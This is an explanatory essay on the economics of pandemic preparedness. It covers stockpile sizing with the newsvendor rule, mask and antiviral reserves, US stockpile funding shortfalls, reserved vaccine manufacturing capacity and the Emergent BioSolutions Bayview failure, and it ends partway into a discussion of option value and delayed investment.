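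The stockpile did hold masks, and it gave out large quantities of protective equipment during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The National Academies' *Preparedness Measures for Resilient Medical Product Supply Chains* recounts that Congress never provided money to replace that equipment. By the time states asked for help in March 2020, the supplies left over from 2009 were past their shelf life. The failure to restock is hard to defend on any reading of the newsvendor rule. If the masks were worth holding in 2008, they were still worth holding in 2010, because the 2009 pandemic had, if anything, raised the estimated arrival rate.

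States had the same trouble. All of Missouri's 300,000 N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter the air, were out of warranty when the outbreak began, Good Morning America reported. Many manufacturers and suppliers also had little to spare because they had moved to just-in-time delivery, which saves money by keeping almost nothing in stock, according to *Pandemic Risk Management* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2020).

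The federal health department placed its first bulk order for N95s on 12 March 2020, ten weeks after China reported the Wuhan cluster. Large deliveries were not due until the end of April, after the expected peak (Fortune, 2020). By early April the stockpile was nearly out of N95s, surgical masks, face shields and gowns (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, *HHS: Federal Stocks Of Protective Equipment Nearly Depleted*, 2020). States bid against one another for what was on the market. *Toward a More Strategic National Stockpile*, by the law professor Troy Rule (2021), cites a count of more than 3,600 American health workers who died of COVID-19 in the pandemic's first year, many of them in the first three months. Better-stocked warehouses would have saved some of them, though it is unclear how many.

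At least 15 states later threw away surplus protective equipment, including more than 18 million masks and 22 million gowns, according to an Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2023). Ohio auctioned 393,000 gowns for $2,451, less than a cent each, and threw away another 7.2 million.

Waste alone does not show that the states bought too much. In the worked example, buying a ten-year batch is the right decision even though it has a 90% chance of expiring unused. A government that treats every expired mask as a scandal will stop stockpiling them. It is harder to excuse buying in the middle of a shortage, when prices are highest, without arranging for anyone to use the goods before they expire.

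### Shelf life and rotation

The simplest way to reduce waste is to find out how long stockpiled products last. A well-stored drug can remain good long after the manufacturer's expiry date. Since the 1980s the US government has run a Shelf Life Extension Program, in which the drug regulator periodically tests samples from federal stockpiles and extends the dates of products that are still stable. In the worked example, doubling the shelf life to 20 years requires some laboratory tests and raises the share of emergencies covered from 47% to 72%.

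Rotation goes further, because the owner sells or uses the oldest goods before they expire and replaces them. If the planner can sell each unused unit for $8 near the end of its life, she risks only $2 on it. The cut-off becomes (10 − 8)/(200 − 8), or about 1%, and the stock covers the smallest 89% of emergencies. Storage costs reduce the gain somewhat, but it is still large.

The National Academies recommend leaving stock rotation to suppliers. A mask maker would keep the government's reserve beside its own warehouse, add new masks to it, and ship the oldest to ordinary customers. The government would either own the masks and have the supplier manage them, or let the supplier own them and pay for masks only when it takes them. Under either arrangement, the government would not have to move goods in and out of its own warehouses before they expire. The Federation of American Scientists wants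 a rotating reserve for N95s and adds that steady government orders would help domestic mask makers stay in business.

However, a reserve that somebody else holds is difficult to check. The National Academies warn that a supplier can promise the same unit to several customers without any of them knowing how many others rely on it. The problem emerges only when they all need it in the same week. Retailers can judge a supplier by its everyday performance, but an emergency reserve may go untested for decades, so the government has to pay for the service and audit it.

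Everyday demand also limits the size of a rotating stock. If hospitals use 100 million masks a year and will accept masks up to three years old, the reserve cannot exceed 300 million. Nerve-agent antidotes have so little everyday demand that hardly any of the stock can rotate, so keeping them available within an hour means some will expire. *Strategic National Stockpile Overview* (Christie, 2026) reports that in 2025 jurisdictions returned 15,448 cases of expired CHEMPACK product and the program shipped out 11,810 cases.

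Rule suggests that hospitals and companies could hold the goods that are easy to rotate, encouraged by a tax credit, while the government supports domestic supply chains for the rest. He also points to laws that discourage private stockpiling. A hospital has less reason to store masks if it expects officials to seize them for less than the market price, or if price-gouging rules stop it from selling them for what they are worth in a shortage.

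Another option is to store ingredients. ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) describes how the United States placed the first active drug ingredients in a new federal reserve at the end of 2025. The National Academies compare this approach to Dell's practice of stocking computer parts and assembling machines to order. Storing ingredients protects against a cut in foreign supplies, but the medicine isn't ready on the first day because a factory still has to make it.

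### The American stockpile in 2026

Christie reports that the national stockpile held about $11.6 billion of goods in March 2026. A former director had earlier put it at over $8 billion. If the goods last ten years on average, replacing them costs about $1.2 billion a year, which is more than the stockpile's entire budget. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* lists that budget as $1 billion for the 2026 fiscal year and requests $938 million for 2027.

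In its multiyear budget, published in July 2026, ASPR concedes that funding "has not kept pace" with what the stockpile should hold. It estimates a five-year shortfall of $4.2 billion if the stockpile receives $750 million a year, the amount the president proposed for 2026. At $938 million a year, the shortfall for 2027 to 2029 alone would still be about $3.7 billion, more than half of the estimated need. Thirteen products, most of them for anthrax, smallpox, Ebola and radiation, account for much of the shortfall. Another federal program paid for their development and first purchase, but the stockpile has to pay for replacements. Replacements would cost $947 million in 2029, about as much as the whole 2027 request.

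The agency estimated its own needs without regard to other claims on the budget, so Congress can reasonably discount the estimates. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations said in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that tough choices lie ahead, particularly if Congress does not grant the full amount. He thinks the government can't set clear priorities because responsibility is scattered. Still, upkeep costs are simple enough to calculate that a much smaller need would be surprising.

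The federal government has narrowed what it intends to store. After an executive order in March 2025, it began a program to help states build stockpiles. Under guidance that Christie summarizes, the federal stockpile holds products that nobody sells commercially, states hold those that are easy to buy, and the two share responsibility for goods that become scarce in emergencies. In March 2026 officials were still discussing what to do with the federal stock of protective equipment. States are supposed to be the first source of ordinary supplies, but ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) acknowledges that they get no dedicated federal money for this role.

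This division makes sense for rotation, because state health systems use gloves and masks every day and can work through old stock, but it is worse for sharing. In 2020, a first wave of cases peaked in New York in April and a summer wave in Florida and California around July and August. Chen and colleagues calculate how a pooled reserve could have been moved between states as the virus spread. Pooling helps most with durable equipment such as ventilators, which can be used in New York in the spring and Florida in the summer. Masks can be used only once, but pooling still allows them to go where the need is most urgent.

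### Antiviral drugs for influenza

Researchers have studied antiviral drugs for influenza more closely than most other emergency stocks. Stored antivirals are ready at once, whereas a matched vaccine takes about six months to produce, according to *Economics of Neuraminidase Inhibitor Stockpiling for Pandemic Influenza, Singapore* (Lee, Phua and colleagues, 2006). The paper found stockpiling worthwhile for Singapore, as other studies did for Israel and Britain.

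Carrasco and colleagues (2011), in *Strategies for antiviral stockpiling for future influenza pandemics*, compared ten countries, from the United States to Zimbabwe, using a combined model of the disease's spread and costs. For the United States, a stockpile cut expected costs over 30 years from $55 billion to $27 billion. For Indonesia, it cut deaths from 11.4 million to 2.3 million. Richer countries did best with enough drugs for at least 15% of their people, rising to 25% if 30% of the drugs went to the wrong places, so good distribution can greatly reduce the stockpile a country needs. At the prices of the time, stockpiling was not cost-effective for two thirds of the world's population. Poorer countries had the most lives to save but could least afford the drugs, and Carrasco and colleagues concluded that these countries would need lower prices and international help.

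Many rich countries aimed to stockpile enough antivirals for about 25% of their population. Britain first bought 14.6 million courses, enough for almost a quarter of its population according to Siddiqui and Edmunds, and at one point it held enough for half. Those stocks are now nearing expiry, and in *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, Gavish and Huppert (2026) question whether governments should simply buy them again. They looked at how many hospital beds patients would need on a given day, using assumptions that were generous to the drugs: the stock was unlimited, everybody with symptoms received treatment, and treatment cut hospital admissions by 30% to 60%.

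In the most severe US planning scenario, about 25% of people fall ill and 12% of those need a hospital bed, which means roughly ten million admissions. At four days each, spread evenly over six weeks, these patients would occupy more than 900,000 beds a day. The study treats anything above 150,000 extra patients as collapse. Because real epidemics have peaks, demand would reach about 2 million beds without drugs. With drugs it would reach 800,000 to 1.4 million, still five to nine times what hospitals could take. In moderate scenarios, like the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, the drugs kept demand manageable.

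So even a free and infinite stockpile would not be enough in the largest events, because hospital beds would run short instead of drugs. This strengthens the lesson of the newsvendor rule. The drugs would still help in a severe pandemic, since the same figures imply that they would keep at least 600,000 people out of hospital at the peak. Gavish and Huppert judge the stockpile by whether it prevents collapse, which is a demanding test. They suggest smaller, targeted reserves alongside temporary restrictions and care at home. The reduction in deaths of about 80% that Carrasco and colleagues found for Indonesia looks optimistic by comparison, although the two models measure different outcomes.

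### Britain's influenza plans

All these studies assume that the next pandemic will be influenza. Britain made much the same assumption before 2020. Oseltamivir, the main drug in its reserve, blocks an enzyme that influenza viruses need and coronaviruses do not have, so no number of courses could have helped against COVID-19.

Masks and gloves bought for influenza also protect nurses against other respiratory viruses. Mengesha and colleagues judge the British response ineffective because the plans had overlooked symptomless spread, but that judgment is too sweeping when applied to the supplies. The part of the preparation that became useless was the drugs, which were the most specific to one virus.

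Putting influenza first was reasonable. Four of the five respiratory pandemics since 1918 were influenza, and Sharma and colleagues still expect it to cause greater losses than coronaviruses. But a product that works only against influenza is harder to justify. If four in five emergencies in the worked example are influenza, the chance of an influenza emergency within ten years is 7.7%, compared with 9.5% for an emergency of any kind. The rule then calls for a stockpile that covers only the smallest 35% of influenza emergencies. A planner who ignores the chance that the emergency won't be influenza will buy too much of the specific drug and, if her budget is fixed, too little of everything else. Mengesha and colleagues report that an official review of British risk planning recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

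### Supplies that only partly fit

Defenders of stockpiles can fairly reply that an imperfect product on the first day can be better than a perfect one six months later. In the planning scenarios that Gavish and Huppert used, a wave of influenza lasts six weeks in the United States, eight in Japan and fifteen in Britain. A matched vaccine that takes six months would miss the first wave in all three countries, and even one delivered within twelve weeks, the US government's goal, would miss the American wave. A vaccine made in advance from existing strains protects less well but could be in use from the start. *Cost-effectiveness of Pharmaceutical-based Pandemic Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (Newall, Wood and colleagues, 2010) found that vaccinating the population with such a product may be cost-effective. The matched vaccine would still be valuable for later waves.

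Real emergencies offer some support. In 2020 federal officials advised health workers to use expired masks from the stockpile, reasoning that these were, in the words of a Becker's Hospital Review headline, *'Better than a bandana or scarf'*. When mpox spread in 2022, the United States could use a vaccine that it had bought against smallpox, a related virus. The vaccine suited mpox well enough, but the stock was too small. The Council on Foreign Relations notes reports that officials had known for years that it held too few doses to stop an outbreak.

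The newsvendor rule shows when this reply holds. In the example, a product that works half as well is worth $100 instead of $200, which raises the cut-off to 10%. The chance of any emergency within ten years is only 9.5%, so the planner should not buy any. If the product also works against other threats, so that emergencies in which it helps arrive at 3% a year, the chance of at least one within ten years rises to 26%, and the stock should cover the smallest 61% of them. Partial fit is therefore a good argument for stockpiling masks, which help a little against many diseases, but a weak one for stockpiling a narrow drug that might help a little against the one disease it was made for.

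The time a stockpile provides is useful only if something better arrives before it runs out. In March 2020, American hospitals needed enough masks to last about seven weeks, until the first large deliveries. If they used 50 million a week, they would have needed 350 million masks, compared with 2.6 billion for a full year. The smaller stock is far easier to justify under the newsvendor rule, provided that factories can meet demand once it runs out.

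## Standing readiness and surge capacity compared

Standing readiness consists of people and machines that somebody pays to keep waiting for an emergency, while surge capacity consists of those that have another job and need time to switch. Both take over when a stockpile runs out. Most real arrangements combine the two, so it is easy to misjudge how soon help will come.

### Four hard cases

When it is unclear whether a resource counts as standing readiness or surge capacity, it helps to ask how much work is still needed to convert it to emergency use when the alarm comes, and who has first claim on it.

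A fire crew on shift is an example of standing readiness. The town pays the crew even on nights without a fire, and its members have no other job to leave when a call comes. If a fire is too big for them, neighboring towns may send engines. Those engines are surge capacity for the town that receives them, but they are standing readiness at home, so their own towns are less safe while they are away.

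Military reservists have civilian jobs for most of the year, so their labor is surge capacity. Their training, their equipment and the state's legal right to call them up are standing readiness, because the army pays to maintain these every year. A planner can easily count the same person twice. For example, a reserve army nurse probably works in a hospital that will need her in a pandemic, so calling her up during one would not increase the total number of nurses available.

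Whether a vaccine plant on retainer counts as standing readiness or surge capacity depends on what the retainer pays for. A plant kept idle with a trained staff is standing readiness. More often, the plant makes other products, and the retainer gives the government first claim on the plant and keeps the switch to emergency production short. The emergency output is then surge capacity, with part of the switch done in advance.

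A list of volunteers is a limited form of surge capacity. It saves officials a few days of finding people, but nobody on it has been trained. If the organization checks licenses, runs training days and arranges insurance beforehand, the list becomes closer to a military reserve in both readiness and cost.

It therefore makes more sense to classify people, equipment, skills and permissions separately than to label the whole arrangement. *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* (Helfrich, Ciolacu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes extra capacity that is always in use from reserves that an organization can activate only after an emergency starts, such as a contracted standby supplier. On the paper's test networks, the measures that helped a system hold out longest were not always the ones that helped it recover fastest. The timing of activation affected this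 trade-off, and the size of the trade-off varied greatly between networks, so no single mix is likely to suit every organization.

### Cost, speed and size

| | Standing readiness | Surge capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | High: wages, rent and upkeep | Low: plans, contracts and lists |
| Speed | Minutes to weeks | Weeks to more than a year |
| Ceiling | Whatever somebody has paid for | Whatever the wider economy can spare |
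| Skill | Fades without drills or real emergencies | Stays sharp for the everyday job, but may not suit the emergency one |
| Use in quiet years | Often little | Full, in its ordinary job |

Recent planning figures for vaccine plants show how much speed and maximum output can differ. The weeks in the table are counted from the decision to start switching a plant to the new vaccine.

| Plant | First doses | Full output | Worldwide output per year |
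|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved by contract | Week 12 | Week 22 | 0.5 billion doses |
| Existing but not reserved | Week 30 | Week 46 | 8.5 billion doses |
| Built after the alarm | Week 48 | Week 64 | 6 billion doses |

A reserved plant has to receive the manufacturing process, set it up and prove that it works. The owner of an unreserved plant first spends about two months planning and another month altering the building. By the time that plant produces its first doses in week 30, a reserved plant of the same size has made a quarter of its annual output. But together, the unreserved plants can eventually produce 17 times as much as the reserved ones. These timings are modelers' assumptions, and a real emergency could easily add delays.

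An organization usually needs some standing readiness to cover the period before the surge arrives. How much it needs depends on how quickly the emergency grows and how long it takes to convert other resources to emergency use. If the need doubles every d weeks and conversion takes b weeks, the need when the surge arrives is 2^(b/d) times what it was at the alarm. Suppose a hospital system has 100 patients at the alarm, the number doubles weekly, and converting ordinary wards takes six weeks. It will have 6,400 patients by then. If conversion takes three weeks, it will have 800. Shortening the conversion by one doubling time halves the standing capacity needed, so rehearsing the conversion of wards can be a better use of money than adding permanent beds. Real outbreaks slow down eventually, so the formula overestimates the need over long delays.

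### The three-layer proposal

*Rethinking Industry's Role in a National Emergency* (2021), by the operations management professors Sodhi and Tang, is the most developed proposal for combining standing readiness and surge capacity with a stockpile. It starts from the uneven demand for medical supplies. Influenza hospitalized an average of 440,000 Americans a year in the decade before COVID-19, while COVID-19 hospitalized 4.1 million in 2020. As a rough guide, Sodhi and Tang suggest planning for demand to reach twice its normal level every two or three years, three to four times every five to ten years, and ten times every 20 to 40 years.

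Preparing for threats that arrive with little warning is like the problem facing a company that makes snow shovels. The company keeps enough stock for a typical winter. For the bad winters that come every five to ten years, it pays suppliers to reserve capacity. For the extreme winter that comes once in a generation, reserving capacity is too expensive, so the company maintains relationships, designs and knowledge of new production methods that it could turn into capacity if it had to.

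Their national version has the same three layers:

1. Inventory, for severe influenza seasons and local epidemics.
2. Reserved capacity, for smaller pandemics. Domestic manufacturers are under contract to make more on short notice.
3. Standby capability, for the largest emergencies. A consortium of companies and researchers, many from outside the medical industry, keeps designs and production methods up to date so that it can create new capacity.

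Public-health planners often use "capacity" and "capability" differently. *The architecture of the European Union's pandemic preparedness and response policy framework* applies a framework in which capacities include trained staff and procedures as well as buildings, and capabilities are the ability to use those capacities effectively.

Whether stock, reserved capacity or standby capability is cheapest depends on how often emergencies occur. Suppose a unit in stock costs $1 a year to keep and nothing more to use. Reserved capacity for one unit costs $0.20 a year plus $4 if the government uses it, and standby capability costs $0.05 a year plus $7. If an emergency needs the unit every n years on average, the cost per use in dollars is n for stock, 0.2n + 4 for reserved capacity and 0.05n + 7 for standby capability.

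| How often the unit is needed | Stock | Reserved capacity | Standby capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2.5 years | $2.50 | $4.50 | $7.13 |
| Every 10 years | $10.00 | $6.00 | $7.50 |
| Every 30 years | $30.00 | $10.00 | $8.50 |

At these invented prices, stock is cheapest for anything needed more than once in five years, and capability is cheapest for anything needed less than once in 20 years. The calculation leaves out delay, which is a disadvantage of the later layers and the reason nerve-agent antidote has to be in stock however rarely anybody needs it.

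Ventilators are Sodhi and Tang's main example. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held 12,700, more than 2,000 of them unusable, while estimates of the extra need ran as high as 115,000. The world's manufacturers could make only 40,000 to 45,000 a year. The federal government turned to other industries, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it put its own orders first. By September the stockpile had an estimated 140,000 ventilators, but physicians considered half of them unsuitable for illnesses like COVID-19, and only a tenth were the full-featured machines that hospitals most often need. The stockpiled machines came from at least 11 manufacturers, so hospital staff would have needed training on many different models.

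Sodhi and Tang conclude that an industry such as car manufacturing cannot switch to medical equipment "on the fly". The September total suggests that it was easier to get many ventilators quickly than to get suitable ones. Standby capability is meant to solve this problem by having designs ready and approved before the emergency. Sodhi and Tang would not store many more ventilators than the 12,700 held in 2020, but they would want them all to be full-featured and to work the same way.

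The capability layer is the least proven part of the proposal. Sodhi and Tang cite America Makes, an industry group with more than 170 members that used 3D printing to make protective equipment for veterans' hospitals during the pandemic. Protective equipment is much simpler than a ventilator, so the example is only modest evidence that a consortium could make complex machines in time.

### When capability is worth its price

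*Preparedness with a system integrating inventory, capacity, and capability for future pandemics* (Li, Sodhi and colleagues, 2023) turned the proposal into a mathematical model. The model has two periods, each with unknown demand. The government can buy stock in either period. It can also reserve capacity for a nonrefundable fee of *r* per unit, then pay a further *s* for each unit it uses. Capability costs *a* per unit to develop. Converting it into capacity takes the whole first period, so it helps only in the second. Only a share *δ*, the conversion yield, becomes working capacity, and each unit then costs *c* to produce, which is more than *s*. Each unit of unmet demand carries a penalty *p* for the resulting illness and death. The government aims to minimize expected total cost.

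Li and colleagues report three main results:

1. Reserved capacity is worth adding to a stockpile only if reserving is cheap enough compared with holding stock. It then reduces the stock needed, the chance of a shortage and the total cost.
2. Capability is worth developing only if a/δ is less than r. The government then needs less stock and less reserved capacity in the second period.
3. A more uncertain yield makes capability less attractive. The government should develop less of it and rely more on stock and reserved capacity, and it still faces a higher chance of a shortage.

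To illustrate the second result, suppose capability costs $2 a unit to develop and the reservation fee is $5. If half of the capability converts successfully, each usable unit costs 2/0.5 = $4, so developing is cheaper. If only 30% converts, each usable unit costs 2/0.3 = $6.67, and reserving is cheaper. The break-even yield is 40%.

In fact capability has to be a little cheaper than the fee, because converted plants cost more to run. The government should keep reserving capacity until the fee for the last unit equals the harm it can expect that unit to prevent, so r = (p − s)q, where q is the chance that demand reaches that unit. A converted unit in the same position is worth (p − c)q. Capability therefore pays only if

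a/δ < r(p − c)/(p − s).

Suppose each missing unit causes $100 of harm, and producing a unit costs $10 in a reserved plant and $15 in a converted one. The threshold is then 5 × 85/90, or $4.72. Capability at $4 is still the better choice, but the break-even yield rises to 42%.

The third result holds even though the average yield has not changed. Suppose the government develops 100 units of capability and will need 50. With a certain yield of 50%, it gets exactly what it needs. If the yield is instead equally likely to be 100% or zero, it still gets 50 units on average, but half the time it has 50 too many and half the time it has none. The surplus prevents no harm, so it cannot make up for the shortage, which averages 25 units. Stock would reduce that shortage because it is already there when the yield is zero, whereas developing twice as much capability would not, because none of it would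 convert.

Reserved capacity would help in the same way. In the model, a government that already reserves some capacity responds by reserving more, and only a government that reserves none adds stock. So the argument for a larger stockpile is strongest where no supplier could make the product under contract and the only alternative is an unproven conversion.

Li and colleagues assume that reserved capacity is perfectly reliable and immediately available. If it worked only 60% of the time, a $5 fee would come to an average of $8.33 per working unit (5/0.6), and even the capability with a 30% yield would be cheaper.

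### The plant that was not ready

America's best-known vaccine reserve did worse than that in 2020. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) recounts that the health department had set up three reserve manufacturing centers in 2012 to produce drugs and vaccines rapidly in a pandemic. The federal share of the contracts was about $400 million, according to ASPR (2012). Of this, $163 million over eight years was for a center run by Emergent BioSolutions.

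In May 2020 the US government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to help make the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. Emergent had to keep the reserved capacity, including its staff, ready. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a congressional staff report for the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Between April and July 2020, federal agencies and the two vaccine companies reviewed the plant five times and found serious deficiencies every time. In June the drug regulator, the FDA, told Emergent it did not consider the plant ready for commercial work. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote privately that "room to improve" was "a huge understatement". The plant started commercial production in late July.

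Emergent hired quickly, and told the government that summer that most of its temporary employees had "little or no pharmaceutical experience". Microbes contaminated several batches in the fall. In March 2021 tests showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's. Johnson & Johnson blamed improper decontamination and waste disposal. Production stopped from April to July, but quality problems continued after it resumed. By August 2022 wasted doses had reached 525 million, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). The FDA had released about 180 million. The government paid Emergent $330 million before ending the contract in November 2021.

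About a quarter of the plant's doses were therefore usable. At that yield, a $5 reservation fee per unit comes to about $20 per working unit. The investigators were Democratic staff examining a Republican administration's contract, but their main evidence is emails and briefings from Emergent, its customers and the FDA. The 180 million usable doses were also very valuable. Texas A&M CIADM, another reserve center, calls itself an important success and reports that the government called on it in 2020 to help expand vaccine production, but it is not a neutral source.

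### What testing and regular use can do

Reserves fail silently because nobody is relying on them. Suppose that faults serious enough to stop a plant arise at a rate φ per year, and that nobody notices them until a full test every τ years, when the owner repairs them. The chance that the plant is out of order when the alarm comes is

1 − (1 − e^(−φτ))/(φτ).

If φ is 20% a year, this chance is about 9% with yearly tests and about 57% with a test every ten years. A fire brigade's weekly callouts test it for free, but somebody has to pay to test a reserve vaccine plant.

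Reviewers found the faults at Bayview after the pandemic had begun. By the summer of 2020 the government badly wanted vaccine and had few other plants available, and in July it paid another $30 million to reserve more space there. If a full production test had exposed the same weaknesses in 2015, there would have been years to fix them or choose another plant. A test also needs consequences, such as withholding the fee until the owner makes the repairs. Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, told the investigators that his agency had wrongly assumed Emergent's past experience would carry over. A trial run of a comparable product could have checked that assumption.

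Regular production is better still because it keeps an experienced crew together. According to planning figures for vaccine plants, an unreserved plant normally takes 30 weeks to switch, but one that already makes a related vaccine takes 12, the same as a reserved plant. The contract must specify whether emergency production takes priority over orders from the plant's usual customers.

Exercises are the best substitute where regular use is impossible. Sodhi and Tang want stress tests or competitions in which manufacturers must show that they can create the required capacity in the required time. Having temporary workers make real batches would have revealed much more about Bayview than a meeting at which managers talked through a plan.

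### What money cannot surge

Some of the work in an emergency has to happen in order. If a project contains S months of serial work and P months of work that people can divide among themselves, then n times the original workforce finishes in

S + P/n

months. Take a year-long project with three months of serial work. Doubling the workforce shortens it to 7.5 months and ten times the workforce to 3.9, but no workforce can finish it in less than three. The formula is generous, because it assumes that the extra workers are as good as the original ones and take no time to organize.

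Experts are often too scarce for that. Training a vaccine manufacturing specialist takes years, and the people who could train newcomers are also needed for the emergency work itself. If each newcomer takes up a tenth of an expert's time, a team of 20 experts that takes on 100 newcomers initially loses half of its expert work. When contamination appeared at Bayview, Emergent acknowledged that its team lacked the expertise to handle it, and AstraZeneca had to send specialists. AI systems that can do expert work might ease this shortage in research, though they would help less on a factory floor.

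Trust is also hard to build in a hurry. In April 2020 international health bodies created COVAX, a partnership to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them fairly among countries. It eventually attracted 191 countries and raised $9.8 billion, but rich countries still made their own deals with manufacturers and bought most of the early supply. COVAX had also been counting on 1.1 billion doses from the Serum Institute of India when the Indian government blocked exports to deal with its own outbreak. By October 2021 COVAX had delivered 341 million of the roughly 2 billion doses it had estimated it would need to distribute by the end of the year. Bollyky, Nuzzo and colleagues (2021), in *Navigating the World that COVID-19 Made*, argue that regional buying arrangements may work better, but only if countries set them up in advance and use them routinely. Familiarity would help, but a government short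 of doses for its own citizens will be tempted to break almost any agreement.

Legal authority is easier to create quickly, since a legislature can pass an emergency law in days, but officials and companies may then spend weeks working out what the law allows. The United States already had the laws it needed for vaccines in 2020. These included the Defense Production Act and a 2006 law that protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits and let the health secretary hold meetings with vaccine developers that would otherwise have broken antitrust rules.

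### How the 2020 vaccines came so quickly

The COVID-19 vaccine effort is probably the most successful surge in medical history. Bollyky and colleagues note that the previous record for bringing a vaccine to market was four years, for mumps. In the ten months to October 2021, manufacturers made 6.4 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine. They usually make 3.5 billion to 5.5 billion doses a year of all other vaccines combined.

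A company normally finishes one stage of vaccine development before paying for the next, because the vaccine may fail. Operation Warp Speed, the American program announced in May 2020, removed much of this waiting by paying to expand production before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It also matched vaccine developers with contract manufacturers and subsidized supplies such as glass vials and bioreactor equipment. A vaccine can need 100 or more such inputs, and a shortage of any one can halt production.

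Funders also paid for several vaccine candidates at once. Of 96 COVID-19 vaccine candidates with known outcomes, 27 (28%) were licensed. If six candidates each had that chance and succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 86%. The true figure is lower because candidates aimed at the same part of the virus can fail for the same reason.

The trials were harder to shorten. A larger trial reaches a reliable number of infections sooner, but it doesn't remove the wait between doses or the follow-up afterward. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted half the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after the second. That adds up to almost 12 weeks, however many people volunteer.

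The quick start depended on research done before the pandemic, which money could not have bought in 2020. Scientists at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had worked with Moderna on an mRNA vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, so researchers already knew a good deal about the structure of the virus and how to deliver a vaccine against it. Bollyky and colleagues judge that without decades of such work, the mRNA vaccines would probably have arrived months or years after vaccines of other types. If the virus had come from a poorly studied family, governments might have had plenty of money but no promising vaccines to fund.

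One proposal is for researchers to develop vaccines in advance against a representative virus from each of the roughly 25 families most likely to cause a pandemic, and to take them through early trials. At an estimated $20 million to $30 million per candidate, one for each family would cost $500 million to $750 million, and replacing those that failed would add to the total. The stored results would shorten the sequence of steps still needed to finish a vaccine for the next virus. In planning figures from CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, such preparation eliminates a 19-week middle stage of trials and cuts the final stage from 18 weeks to eight. Going below the 12-week minimum of 2020 would require regulators to accept smaller trials that rely more on signs of immunity in the blood.

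### Reserving vaccine capacity today

This research is part of the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have a safe and effective vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. If it succeeds, manufacturing will cause a larger share of the delay. Suppose regulators approve a vaccine in week 14 and plants begin switching to it seven weeks before approval. Reserved plants would produce their first doses in week 19 and unreserved ones in week 37. Without reserved plants, the world would have an approved vaccine but no large-scale supply for 23 weeks. If approval took a year, the first doses would come in week 57 or week 75. Reserving plants saves 18 weeks in both cases, which is about half of the total wait for the faster vaccine and about a quarter for the slower one.

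*Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) calls for plants that are kept running and ready to switch ("warm-base manufacturing"), and for a library of vaccines that have already passed early trials.

Governments have already reserved some vaccine capacity. The European Union has reserved 325 million doses a year for €160 million a year, or about $0.53 per dose. The United States has reserved about 150 million. At two doses per person, the European reserve could vaccinate a little over a third of the EU's population in a year.

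Readiness bought by the year is worth its price if λL > c. At the 1.5% yearly chance of a severe pandemic that Glennerster and colleagues used, a yearly fee of $0.53 to reserve one dose of yearly capacity is worth paying if that capacity is worth at least 0.53/0.015, or about $35, when the pandemic comes. If a dose costs $6 from a reserved plant and $19 when bought in a rush, the lower price accounts for $13 of that. Earlier vaccination has to be worth the other $22, which is far less than the $5,800 that capacity for one course a year was worth in early 2021.

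The reservation would be worth its fee even if the plants proved as unreliable as Bayview. With a quarter of the doses usable, the break-even value rises to about $140. The greater danger is that a government counts on all 325 million doses and makes no other arrangements. Reserving five times as much capacity as today would cost about $1.3 billion a year at the current fee, though the fee would probably rise as governments ran out of plants that were cheap to reserve.

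Finding a dependable source for that money may be harder than justifying it. IPPS (2026), the secretariat for the 100 Days Mission, warned in January that political and economic support for preparedness had weakened while science was still advancing. Defense ministries, which already pay for forces they hope not to use, are one possible partner. In August, the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) announced a study, carried out with CEPI and the research institute RAND Europe, of how defense and health agencies could work together on the mission.

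## Option value: when waiting pays and when it does not

A government asked to reserve vaccine plants can always say that it will know more next year, and sometimes that is a good reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value." They developed the argument for delay for ordinary business investments, and it assumes that the money cannot be recovered once it is spent, that useful information will arrive in the meantime, and that the choice will still be available afterward. When a threat leaves little time to respond, the last assumption often fails because the choice is gone by the time the information arrives.

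### A factory worth delaying

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the argument with a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory is ready at once, costs nothing to run and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year.

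If the firm builds now, it earns $100 today and an expected $100 in every later year. Those earnings have a present value of $1,100, so building now is worth 1,100 − 800 = $300. Business schools usually teach that a firm should make any investment whose present value exceeds its cost, and by that rule the firm should build.

But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price has risen. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. This has a one-half chance of happening, and the profit comes a year later, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 850/1.1 = $386. That is $86 more than building now, because the firm avoids spending $800 on a factory worth only $550.

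The two plans are equally good if the factory costs $642. If it costs less, the income the firm gives up by waiting matters more than the risk of a bad purchase. Buying a $700 factory today would bring an expected profit of $400, but the firm should still wait.

### The three premises

The firm in this example cannot sell the factory. If it could sell the factory next year for the full $800, building now would be worth $414, which is more than waiting is worth. Building now is better than waiting at any guaranteed resale price above $740. Emergency preparations differ considerably in how much of their cost can be recovered. A government can recover most of the cost of masks if hospitals will buy them before they expire, but it cannot recover the cost of a vaccine trial.

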